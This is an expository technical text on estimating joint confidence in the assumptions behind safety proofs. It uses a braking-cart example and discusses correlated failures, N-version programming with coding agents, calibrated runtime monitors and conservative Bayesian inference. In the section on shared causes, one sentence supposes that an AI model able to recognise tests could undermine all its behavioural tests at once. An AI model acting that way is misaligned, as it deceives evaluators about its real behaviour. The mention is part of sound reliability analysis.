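A joint confidence of 0.885 does not mean that the cart has an 11.5% chance of hitting the wall, because a broken assumption is often harmless. The law of total probability applies here as it did to software that may be perfect. The theorem rules out a collision when all the assumptions hold, which leaves

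P(collision) = P(collision if any fails) × P(any fails).

Suppose that one violation in twenty leads to a collision. The risk on the next mission is then at most

0.05 × 0.115 = 0.575%.

The "one in twenty" figure needs evidence too. Engineers could simulate random but realistic violations of the assumptions and count the collisions. Without such evidence, the assessor should set the factor to 1, which leaves a risk of up to 11.5%.

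Bloomfield and Rushby show how confidence that a system has no faults can reduce the testing it needs. Early regulators of nuclear protection systems in effect gave no credit for such confidence, and typically required extensive tests to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the system had no faults, tests showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands would have met the same target. Aviation rules seem to do the reverse and assume that a faulty system will fail. Meeting a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would then require 0.999999999 confidence that the system has no faults, which Bloomfield and Rushby rightly call implausible.

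A single factor for all violations can hide large differences. If hi is the probability of a collision when assumption i fails, then

P(collision) ≤ d1h1 + d2h2 + … + dnhn.

Suppose a wrong specification leads to a collision on one mission in ten, because workers often carry the long load, and each of the other failures does so on one mission in fifty. The bound is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.065 × 0.02 = 0.63%. The specification accounts for less than half of the joint doubt but about four-fifths of the risk, which is another reason to survey the loads first.

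The formula also suggests a way to reduce risk without more confidence in any assumption. In the earlier examples of single failures, the cart hit the wall at no more than 3.5 m/s, so a buffer that safely absorbs an impact at 4 m/s would make all of those collisions harmless. The five doubts would stay the same, but most of the factors hi would be much smaller, since they would now count only harmful collisions.

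Suppose the whole 11.5% concerns faults that are present in either every mission or none, like a wrong specification. Over 1,000 missions, there is then an 88.5% chance of no collisions and an 11.5% chance of about 50. The 0.575% per mission gives an average of between five and six collisions, but the actual number will almost certainly not be close to that. In practice, somebody would stop the cart long before the fiftieth collision, probably after the first.

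### When doubt about the argument exceeds the calculated risk

By the same law, a small chance that an argument is flawed can greatly increase an extremely low risk estimate. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it is. The flawed case then adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about 1,000 times the reported figure.

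A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors don't always lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws should be higher, although Ord and colleagues add that the hard sciences may be more reliable.

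To estimate the probability that an argument is sound, they apply the chain rule to its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

The last factor is unconditional because the arithmetic can be correct even if the theory is wrong. For the cart, the theory would be Newton's mechanics, the model would be steady braking with a bounded push, and the calculations would include the stored table of braking distances.

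Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the American collider RHIC started up, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into the same material. One analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

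That comparison sets the probability of a mistake against the probability of a disaster, but a mistake in a safety argument does not make the danger real. The 0.3% has to be multiplied by the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and the result exceeds 2 in a billion only if that chance is above about one in 1.5 million. Ord and colleagues include this factor in their formula and admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it. Their history of the case is also somewhat reassuring. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After they corrected for this, the estimated limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion per year.

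Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for flaws in a report raises a very low risk estimate. The true risk could also be lower than reported, but a figure of one in a billion can fall very little and rise a great deal. They agree that the correction is trivial for ordinary risks, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, still 100 times the reported figure.

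It may still be possible to establish that a risk is very low. A second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first reduces the chance that both are flawed. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that any tiny black holes the collider produced would evaporate, that they would be harmless for another reason if they did not, and that the survival of very dense stars would rule out a danger to the Earth even if both of these arguments failed.

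The cart is an extreme case of the problem because the theorem gives a risk of exactly zero when its assumptions hold. Replacing that zero with one in a billion would raise the bound of 0.575% by less than a millionth of a percentage point. Refining the proof further would therefore barely change the risk, unless it allowed the designer to drop or weaken an assumption.

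## How assumption failures correlate

Positive correlation between failures makes it more likely that all the assumptions hold, but it makes backups less useful. For example, the cart's disturbance bound has a doubt of 2% and its model class has a doubt of 3%. If their failures are independent, both assumptions hold with probability 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 0.9625.

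The higher figure follows from the definition of correlation. For two events, it is the amount by which the probability of both exceeds the product of their separate probabilities, divided by the product of their standard deviations. An event with probability d has a standard deviation of √(d(1 − d)), so with correlation ρ

P(both fail) = d1d2 + ρ√(d1(1 − d1) d2(1 − d2)).

For doubts of 2% and 3%, this is 0.0006 + 0.5 × 0.0239, or about 0.0125. The sum of doubts counts this overlap twice, so the calculation has to add it back once:

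P(both hold) = 1 − 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.0125 = 0.9625.

Now suppose the 2% and 3% are the chances that a speed sensor and its backup fail, so the cart is in danger only if both do. The same correlation raises the chance of a double failure from 0.06% to about 1.25%. With the main sensor alone, the risk would be 2%. The backup would remove nearly all of that risk if the failures were independent, but with this correlation it removes less than half.

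A correlation of 0.5 is very strong for events this rare. If the main sensor fails, the probability that the backup also fails is 63% instead of 3%. Negative correlation can do little harm when every assumption has to hold. At worst, the two failures never coincide, which lowers the joint confidence from 0.9506 to 0.95, the lower Fréchet bound.

### Common causes in the world and in the evidence

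Wind can push the cart and also shake its distance sensor. Suppose the wind is strong on 10% of missions. On those missions, the push exceeds the bound 20% of the time and the sensor misleads the cart 10% of the time, independently of each other. On calm missions, neither happens. The overall doubts are then 2% and 1%, as in the cart's assessment. Both assumptions fail on 0.2% of missions, ten times as often as they would if the failures were independent across all missions, but the joint confidence is only slightly higher, at 0.972 instead of 0.970.

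The average of 0.972 covers missions that differ widely. In strong wind, the probability that both assumptions hold is only 0.72, so an operator who can feel the wind shouldn't rely on the average. Double failures are also more dangerous than single ones, as in the earlier example where a cart that brakes at 15 m had both a stronger push and a misread speed.

Records from American nuclear plants confirm that environmental conditions are a common source of joint failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate how often a failure in a pair of similar parts disables both. For motor-driven pumps, the estimate is about 1.1% across all causes but 3.5% for environmental causes, which include heat, vibration and debris.

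Assumptions can also fail together because the evidence for them shares a weakness. If the same hurried engineer surveyed the lengths of the cart's loads and checked the code that reads the braking table, both assumptions are more likely to be false, even though the loads and the code have no physical connection. A shared data set, simulator or software library can have the same effect, as when two neural-network verifiers relied on the same faulty library. An AI model that recognises tests could undermine all its behavioural tests at once.

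The two kinds of common cause need different remedies. Wind comes and goes, so the cart's logs will eventually show strong pushes and bad readings together, and the designer can shield the sensor or stop running the cart in high wind. A simulator that leaves something out does so in every run, so rerunning it will not reveal the omission. The assessor needs evidence from a different source, such as a test on the real floor.

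### What one failure suggests about the rest

A simple model shows how much a shared cause, such as the quality of the engineering, can matter. Suppose there is a 90% probability that the engineering was sound. Each of five assumptions holds with probability 0.995 if the engineering was sound and 0.9 if it was not, and in either case the assumptions are independent. These values are illustrative and separate from the cart's five confidences.

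Each assumption then has an overall confidence of 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9855. Suppose a test shows that one of them is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the engineering was sound drops from 90% to

(0.9 × 0.005) / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 31%.

The probability that the other four all hold is now

0.31 × 0.995⁴ + 0.69 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.76.

The table compares this model with one in which the assumptions are independent and each has the same confidence of 0.9855.

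| Probability | Shared quality | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| All five hold, before any test | 0.937 | 0.930 |
| The other four hold, after one has failed | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Two particular assumptions both fail | 0.10% | 0.02% |

Before the test, the two models give almost the same joint confidence. The correlation between any two failures is only 0.06, but after one failure, the doubt that the remaining four all hold is 24% in one model and 6% in the other.

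Repairing the false assumption does not remove this extra doubt, because the repair does not improve the other work. A few successful checks do not remove it either. A failure is 20 times as probable under unsound engineering as under sound engineering (0.1 against 0.005), while a success is only 1.1 times as probable under sound engineering as under unsound, so it would take about 30 successes to offset one failure. Auditing the engineering itself, by finding out who did the work and how they checked it, could resolve the doubt sooner.

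The result depends on how likely each assumption is to hold when the engineering is unsound. If that probability were 0.95, the confidence in the other four after a failure would be 0.89 instead of 0.76. An organization's past projects are probably the best guide to it, provided somebody recorded which assumptions later turned out to be false.

### Errors that share a margin

Even independent errors can combine to cause a collision if they use up the same margin. Suppose the cart starts braking 13.5 m from the wall and needs 12.5 m to stop (ignoring the brake's delay), which leaves a margin of 1 m. If its true speed is 10.3 m/s when the sensor shows 10, it needs another 0.76 m to stop. A load that sticks out 0.3 m uses up another 0.3 m. Either error alone fits within the margin, but together they take up 1.06 m, and under the worst allowed push the load hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s.

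An assessor who compared each error with the whole metre of slack would conclude that both were acceptable. The list of assumptions must therefore divide the slack between the errors or include a claim about their total. Adding the separate distances can also underestimate the total. A push of 1.5 m/s² adds 1.79 m to the stopping distance and the speed error adds 0.76 m, which sum to 2.55 m. When both occur, the cart needs an extra 2.66 m because it must lose the extra speed with weaker net braking.

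A shared margin can reverse the effect of correlation. Suppose two errors each change the distance needed by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 m. The designer can reserve a separate margin of 0.5 m for each error or a shared margin of 1 m for both. The table gives the probability that the margin is enough.

| Use of the slack | Independent errors | Perfectly correlated errors |
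|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m reserved for each | 90.7% | 95.2% |
| 1 m shared | 99.1% | 95.2% |

Correlation helps when the reserves are separate, again because the overruns coincide. It hurts when the errors draw on a shared metre, because perfectly correlated errors always grow together, while independent ones often partly cancel. An engineer who claims 99.1% is assuming independence, which summing the doubts does not require.

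### Tracing one specification through a network

An assessor who can describe how the doubts influence each other can put them in a Bayesian network. Each node stands for a statement, and each arrow for a direct influence. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about software testing. Engineers write a program from a specification and test it against an oracle, which is whatever decides whether each result is right. They derive the oracle from the same specification, so one mistake there can make the program wrong and lead the oracle to approve its wrong results. With Z for the specification, S for the program, O for the oracle and T for the test outcome, the network's arrows correspond to the factors in

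P(Z, S, O, T) = P(Z) × P(S given Z) × P(O given Z) × P(T given S and O).

No arrow links the program and the oracle. Only the specification connects their errors, so someone who knew whether the specification was correct would learn nothing about the oracle from a fault in the program.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their probabilities are "plucked from the air". The specification is correct with probability 99%. The program is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct and 50% if it is not. The oracle is correct with probability 95% if the specification is correct and 2% if it is not. An incorrect program passes its tests 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with an incorrect one. A correct program always passes with a correct oracle and half the time with an incorrect one. The table shows how the incorrect programs fare in the tests.

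| Specification | Program is incorrect | An incorrect program passes | Program is incorrect and passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99% | 6.25% | 0.06% |
| Incorrect | 0.50% | 29.5% | 0.15% |

In the bottom row, 0.50% is 0.01 × 0.5, and 29.5% is the average of 5% and 30%, weighted by the 2% chance that the oracle is correct and the 98% chance that it is bad.

About 96% of all programs pass, so passing the tests reduces the doubt about a program from 1.49% to roughly 0.22%. An oracle with the same overall reliability but no connection to the specification would reduce it to 0.10%. The tests also miss incorrect specifications much more often than other errors. An incorrect specification is present in a third of all incorrect programs, but in 70% of those that pass.

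These results come from recalculating the network from its inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect program passes 33% of the time, but the only entries for incorrect programs in their table are 5% and 30%, so the figure cannot exceed 30%. The inputs give about 14%. The mistake matters little to the example, since they value such networks mainly for "what if" questions. For instance, if the engineers begin testing only after a review has found the specification easy to test, the same inputs give a doubt of less than 0.1% after a pass, because the review tends to catch bad specifications and the oracles that come from them.

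### Testing combined with verification

A network can also show how much a new kind of evidence adds to the assessor's existing evidence. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) considers a claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One argument for the claim, or "leg", is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure. This gives 99% confidence in the claim if the oracle that judges the test results is right and every failure rate seemed equally probable beforehand. The other leg is a formal verification of the system against its specification. To be cautious, Littlewood and Wright assumed that a wrong oracle passes every test and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification.

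In one example, the specification is correct with probability 80%, and verification against a correct specification is never wrong. The remaining doubt then depends on how often the oracle is right when the specification is wrong. If it always is, the tests still work and the doubt is 0.022%. If it never is, neither the tests nor the verification is any use in those cases, and the doubt is 9.8%, about 450 times as high.

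With less extreme beliefs, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. The second leg clearly helped, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%, less than a third of the correct figure.

Littlewood and Wright also found that good news can lower confidence. In one example, the assessor starts with 80.0% confidence in the claim. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and successful testing alone (10,006 tests) raises it to 99.96%. But if the verification succeeds after the tests have, confidence falls from 99.96% to 96.7%. This happens because the assessor is almost sure that the system has some fault, however small, which verification against a correct specification would expose. A successful verification therefore suggests that the specification is wrong, and a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle. The probability that both are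 wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%, so the tests are weaker evidence.

This assessor was more than 99.9% sure of the specification beforehand, and Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold such beliefs. They also proved that more tests without failures can never reduce confidence in a claim that the system is perfect. Still, the reversal is a good reason to consider other explanations for a success. For the cart, 150 missions with no strong push recorded might mean that the floor is smooth or that the accelerometer is insensitive. Giving the cart a hard shove and reading the log would help show which.

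### Programs written independently

Engineers have often tried to make failures independent by giving the work to separate teams. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, without discussing the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. In a million random tests, six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten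 times as many as independence would predict, and on two tests eight versions failed at once.

The shared mistakes occurred at both universities. For example, more than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° but forgot that this is also true at 180°. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They limited their conclusion to their own application and said that N-version programming might still work, though less well than the theory of independent failures predicts.

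AI coding agents now make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that agents wrote with different models and languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

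Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues regard this improvement as strong evidence for the method, but the average would have fallen to about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. Most of the improvement came from outvoting a single program with 10,469 failures.

Using different AI models helps to some extent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They found that voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

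Independence is hard to prove by testing, even where it exists. If two programs fail independently, each once in 10,000 runs, they fail together once in 100 million runs. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. A second engineer who rewrites the cart's table-reading code will probably catch careless slips, but may well repeat a mistake that the problem makes likely.

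### Beta factors and copulas

The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for common causes among similar parts. It supposes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. For two sensors that each have a doubt of q,

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q = 2% and β = 10%, the probability that both sensors fail is 0.23%, compared with 0.04% if they were independent. Most of the 0.23% comes from the common cause, so halving q would only about halve the risk, whereas with independent sensors it would cut the risk to a quarter.

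To estimate β, engineers need records of many failures, including how many disabled several parts at once. Even the nuclear industry is running short of such records. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 common-cause events a year in American plants from 1997 to 2001, but 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety but makes estimates of β less certain. Where records are missing, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 offers a checklist of 37 questions that engineers can use to work out a value for β. Neither method suits the cart's five assumptions, which are not similar parts and have no history of failures to count.

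A more flexible method is a copula, a formula that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. The Gaussian copula gives each assumption a hidden score that follows a bell curve and can be correlated with the other scores. An assumption fails if its score falls below a threshold set by its doubt. For doubts of 2% and 3%, a correlation of 0.5 between the scores gives a 0.45% chance that both assumptions fail, while a correlation of 0.5 between the failures themselves gives 1.25%. Anyone who quotes a correlation should therefore say which kind it is.

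Five assumptions have ten such correlations, one for each pair. The choice of copula also matters, because two copulas with the same correlations can give quite different probabilities for rare joint failures. To fit a copula, engineers need many joint measurements, such as the strongest push and the largest sensor error on each mission. The cart's logs could supply these for the disturbance bound and the state estimate, but not for the model class and the specification, each of which is either right on all missions or wrong on all of them. For those two, the assessor has to look for particular common causes, such as a shared engineer or data set, and keep 0.885 as the joint confidence in the meantime.

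## Updating confidence while the system operates

The assessor calculated the cart's joint confidence of 0.885 before the next mission began. Once the cart is moving, its sensors may show that this mission is unusually windy or that the speed reading is drifting. Over many missions, a record without collisions should reduce the 11.5% doubt.

### Composing the outputs of monitors

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) introduces a three-step method for estimating, during a run, the probability that a proof still applies. Engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions, showing that a logical formula over them (for the cart, "A1 and A2 and … and A5") implies safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption, a program that uses the observations so far to estimate the probability that the assumption holds,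 and calibrate it against recorded runs. Finally, they combine the monitors' outputs using a rule that suits the formula. If an assumption is hard to monitor, they can replace it with a stronger one that is easier to check. The replacement must imply the original, so the estimated probability errs on the low side.

Suppose the cart's disturbance monitor outputs 0.9 on half of all occasions, when the assumption in fact holds 80% of the time, and 0.5 on the other half, when it holds 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between the output M and the true frequency of the assumption A:

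ECE = E | P(A given M) − M |.

Here it is the average of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15. The conservative calibration error is the largest gap in the dangerous direction:

CCE = max over p of [ p − P(A given M = p) ].

Here the CCE is 0.1, because it does not count an output of 0.5 that should have been 0.7, which only causes false alarms. If the CCE is zero or less, the monitor never overstates the probability. A well-calibrated monitor can still be useless, since one that always output 0.75, the overall frequency in this example, would have no calibration error but would never warn of anything.

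Ruchkin and colleagues use Platt scaling to calibrate a monitor. They convert each output m to its log-odds, ln(m/(1 − m)), apply a straight-line formula, and convert the result back to a probability. They choose the slope and intercept that best fit recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held. They can also weight the fit so that it penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Each monitor can have its own calibration data, so separate teams can work on different monitors.

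For two assumptions that must both hold, the simplest rule multiplies the two outputs. If the monitors' calibration errors never exceed ε₁ and ε₂ at any output, the product's expected calibration error is at most

max [ 4ε₁ε₂, √(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₁ε₂ ].

With errors of at most 0.05 and outputs whose standard deviation is 0.2, the bound is about 0.14.

The theorem has three conditions. The two assumptions must be independent of each other given the composed output. Each assumption must be independent of the composed output given its own monitor's output. And knowing the composed output must not increase the variance of either monitor. The first condition is odd because it can fail even when the product is right. A product of 0.5 can come from monitor outputs of 1 and 0.5, or of 0.5 and 1. If both cases are equally common and the monitors are perfectly calibrated, each assumption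 holds 75% of the time, so independence would make both hold 56% of the time. They actually both hold 50% of the time, as the product predicts. The conditions are therefore sufficient for the bound but not necessary for the product to be accurate.

### From the assumptions to actual safety

A monitor of assumptions predicts accidents well only if broken assumptions usually lead to accidents. Ruchkin and colleagues call such assumptions safety-relevant. The assumptions are safety-relevant up to e2 if the modelled system, when it violates them, stays safe with a probability of at most e2. Likewise, the model is safety-relevant up to e1 if the real system, when it behaves in a way the model does not include, stays safe with a probability of at most e1. If e3 is the composed monitor's expected calibration error against the assumptions, its expected calibration error against safety is at most

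e1 + e2 + e3.

Designers normally want a system to stay safe even when its assumptions fail, which is the opposite of safety relevance. In the earlier illustration, the cart survived 19 violations out of 20, so e1 + e2 must be at least 0.95 and the bound is nearly worthless. A tighter bound is available from the step just before the end of the proof, where e1 + e2 is still multiplied by the probability that the assumptions fail. Keeping that factor gives 0.95 × 0.115, or about 0.11, plus e3.

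Another of their theorems suits the cart better because it does not require safety relevance. If the assumptions are sufficient for safety, the composed monitor overstates the probability of safety by no more than it overstates the probability that the assumptions hold. So a monitor that is conservative about the assumptions is also conservative about safety, although it may raise many false alarms.

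### A mountain car and an underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, each with a neural-network controller and two assumptions. One is a mountain car, which is too weak to drive straight up its hill and has to gain speed on the opposite slope first. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. One assumption covers the car's starting position and sensor errors. The other requires the car to move as the model predicts on the gentler of two possible hills, and a monitor tests this against the last six observations. The data came from 2,002 runs.

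The underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. The safety guarantee depends on the assumptions that the vehicle's position and heading lie in the verified region, and that its motion and sensor measurements match the model. There were only 194 runs, and in about a third of them a fin jammed and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

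The researchers repeated each evaluation 20 times, calibrating on a random half of the data and testing on the other half. The table gives average errors relative to actual safety. The power product is the square of the ordinary product, and the weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less.

| Rule | Mountain car, ECE | Mountain car, CCE | Underwater vehicle, ECE | Underwater vehicle, CCE |
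|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of starting or current state alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Monitor of model consistency alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Power product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

For the mountain car, the product was clearly better calibrated than either monitor alone. For the underwater vehicle, it was no better calibrated than the state monitor alone, since the difference of 0.004 is much smaller than the variation between repetitions (0.03 to 0.04). The product reduced the worst overconfidence in both systems. These results depend on assumptions that mattered for safety, since when they failed, the mountain car was still safe only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle only 6%.

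The weighted average did badly, as the theory predicted. If one monitor outputs 1 and the other 0, the assumptions certainly do not both hold, but an equally weighted average is 0.5. The power product made the underwater vehicle's monitor conservative but made its average error much larger. It hardly helped for the mountain car, because the overconfidence was in outputs above 0.9, and squaring 0.98 only lowers it to 0.96. Logistic regression did well in both cases, but it needs joint records of both monitors and both assumptions, so the monitors can no longer be developed separately.

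Penalizing overconfidence during calibration also had mixed results. For the underwater vehicle, it lowered the product's conservative error to −0.08 but tripled the expected error to 0.31. For the mountain car, the conservative error barely changed, from 0.180 to 0.176, because the consistency monitor had become more cautious on average but less cautious when it was at least 90% confident, which is when caution matters most. With a conservative error of 0.18, an output of 0.95 could mean a 77% chance of safety. Ruchkin and colleagues sensibly suggest using such monitors as an early warning, not as the final measure of safety.

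### Whether a shared cause makes the product unsafe

Ruchkin and colleagues remark that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations. For assumptions that must all hold, the arithmetic points the other way:

P(A1 and A2) = P(A1) × P(A2) + covariance of A1 and A2.

A shared cause, such as the wind that both pushed the cart and shook its sensor in the earlier example, normally makes the covariance positive. The product of the individual probabilities is then lower than the probability that all the assumptions hold, so it is a conservative estimate. The remark would be right for redundant sensors, where only one has to work, but both case studies required every assumption to hold.

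Multiplying the probabilities can also produce a larger error once the cart is moving. Before a mission, the doubts are small and the product is close to the lower Fréchet bound. During a mission, two monitors might each output 0.5. The product is then 0.25, while the true joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.5. A shared cause can also mislead both monitors. If they both rely on one speed sensor, a fault that was absent from the calibration data could keep both outputs high while both assumptions fail.

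### What the cart's monitors can detect

A monitor can check an assumption only if the data collected during the mission contain evidence about it. The cart can check the disturbance bound by comparing its measured acceleration with the model's prediction. It can check the state estimate if it has a second instrument, such as a radar, to compare with the wheel sensor. A filter that already accounts for the estimate's uncertainty still needs this check, because it relies on the reported uncertainty being right. The cart can only partly check the model class, because a fading brake shows up in the residuals only after braking has begun.

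Errors in the specification and the stored braking table leave no such traces. A cart with an overhanging load moves exactly as predicted until the load hits the wall, and a cart with a wrong braking table still follows the table. The assessor therefore has to keep the design-time confidence in both unchanged during the mission.

This limits how far the monitors can raise the lower bound. Even if they removed all doubt about the disturbance and the state estimate, the bound would rise only from 0.885 to 0.915, because doubts of 3%, 0.5% and 5% would remain about the model class, the numerics and the specification. The monitors can lower the bound much further. If a gust reduces the disturbance monitor's output to 0.6, the bound falls to about 0.5, and the cart should slow down.

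The monitor also has to detect the stronger push while the cart still has room to stop. Against a push of 1.5 m/s², a cart at 10 m/s needs 15.7 m to stop, including the brake's delay, but the filter does not intervene until 13.8 m remain. An alarm with 15 m remaining would therefore be too late, even though the filter would not yet have intervened. The time limit favours a monitor that reacts quickly over one that averages for a long time.

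### Subjective logic and immediate penalties

Subjective logic is a way of calculating with opinions that keeps lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. An opinion divides a total of 1 between belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the usual formulas are

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The cart's 150 clean missions give a belief of 0.987, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.013. Splitting the uncertainty evenly between belief and disbelief gives a probability of 99.3%, the same as updating a uniform prior on those missions.

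*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses such opinions to update confidence in claims about a component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, the component found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In a driving simulator, a safety performance indicator (a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim) then recorded a violation for each camera frame in which the component missed at least half of the nearby cones. The method formed a new opinion every ten frames.

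The update first adds the new observations to the old ones, which reduces uncertainty. It then moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations in the latest window. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues state that this is not Bayes' rule. They want confidence to grow slowly without violations and fall immediately after one. In their simulations, belief in the claim dropped after violations and then recovered slowly. A short night-time run left much of the uncertainty in place because it supplied little evidence.

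The penalty can be severe. Suppose one of the cart's next ten missions brings a push above 1 m/s². Counting alone would lower the probability that the next mission stays within the bound from 99.3% to 98.8%. If the penalty is a simple proportion of the belief, it removes a further twelfth, leaving about 0.90. Counting alone would give the same belief only after about 14 violations in 160 missions. With windows of 100 missions instead of ten, the penalty for the same push would reduce the belief by only about 1%.

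An opinion updated like this works as an alarm level, and an operator could reasonably stop the cart when it falls below some threshold. But the assessor can no longer include it as a probability in the sum of doubts, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of window. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful for video of a single stretch of road. Finally, the simulator had the position of every cone, but a real car has no record of the cones it missed, so it would need some other sign of a violation.

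### Missions without a collision

Suppose the cart completes 1,000 more missions without hitting anything. Calculating the next mission's collision risk from this record with Bayes' rule requires a prior for the collision rate, and the assessor has only part of one. There is a probability of 0.885 that all the assumptions hold, in which case the theorem implies a collision rate of zero. Nobody knows how to divide the remaining 0.115 among the rates above zero.

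Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, and then uses the worst prior consistent with it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) gave an early formal treatment in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. For a system that may be free of faults, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that the worst prior puts all the probability that the system has faults on a single failure rate. This is because any spread of that probability over different rates can be replaced by one rate that makes the failure-free record equally probable and future failure at least as probable.

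If that rate is q, a cart with a false assumption completes n clean missions with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With p for the probability that the rate is zero, Bayes' rule gives

risk on the next mission = (1 − p) q (1 − q)ⁿ / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ).

The table applies this to the cart, with p = 0.885 and n = 1,000.

| Collision rate if an assumption is false | Remaining doubt after 1,000 clean missions | Risk on the next mission |
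|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.5% | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6% | 4.6 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.09% | 0.4 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0006% | 0.006 in 100,000 |

A high rate would almost certainly have caused a collision by now, and a very low one does little harm. The worst rate lies between them, at about 1 in 960, and leaves a risk of about 4.6 in 100,000. No other way of spreading the 11.5% gives a higher figure. Since q(1 − q)ⁿ is never more than 0.37/n, the risk is always below

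((1 − p)/p) × 0.37/n,

so ten times as many clean missions reduce this limit to a tenth.

This result depends a good deal on the theorem and the evidence for its assumptions. An assessor who ignored both and started from the uniform prior would put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean missions, and would need about 22,000 clean missions to reach 4.6 in 100,000.

Keeping the 0.885 but spreading the remaining doubt evenly over all collision rates from 0 to 100% can make later risk estimates far too low. Before any missions, this prior seems cautious, since it gives an average collision rate of 50% if an assumption is false. But Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this pessimism is deceptive, because a clean record quickly rules out the high rates. For the cart, the result would be a risk of 1.3 in 10 million, about 350 times lower than the worst case.

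### How far ahead the record reaches

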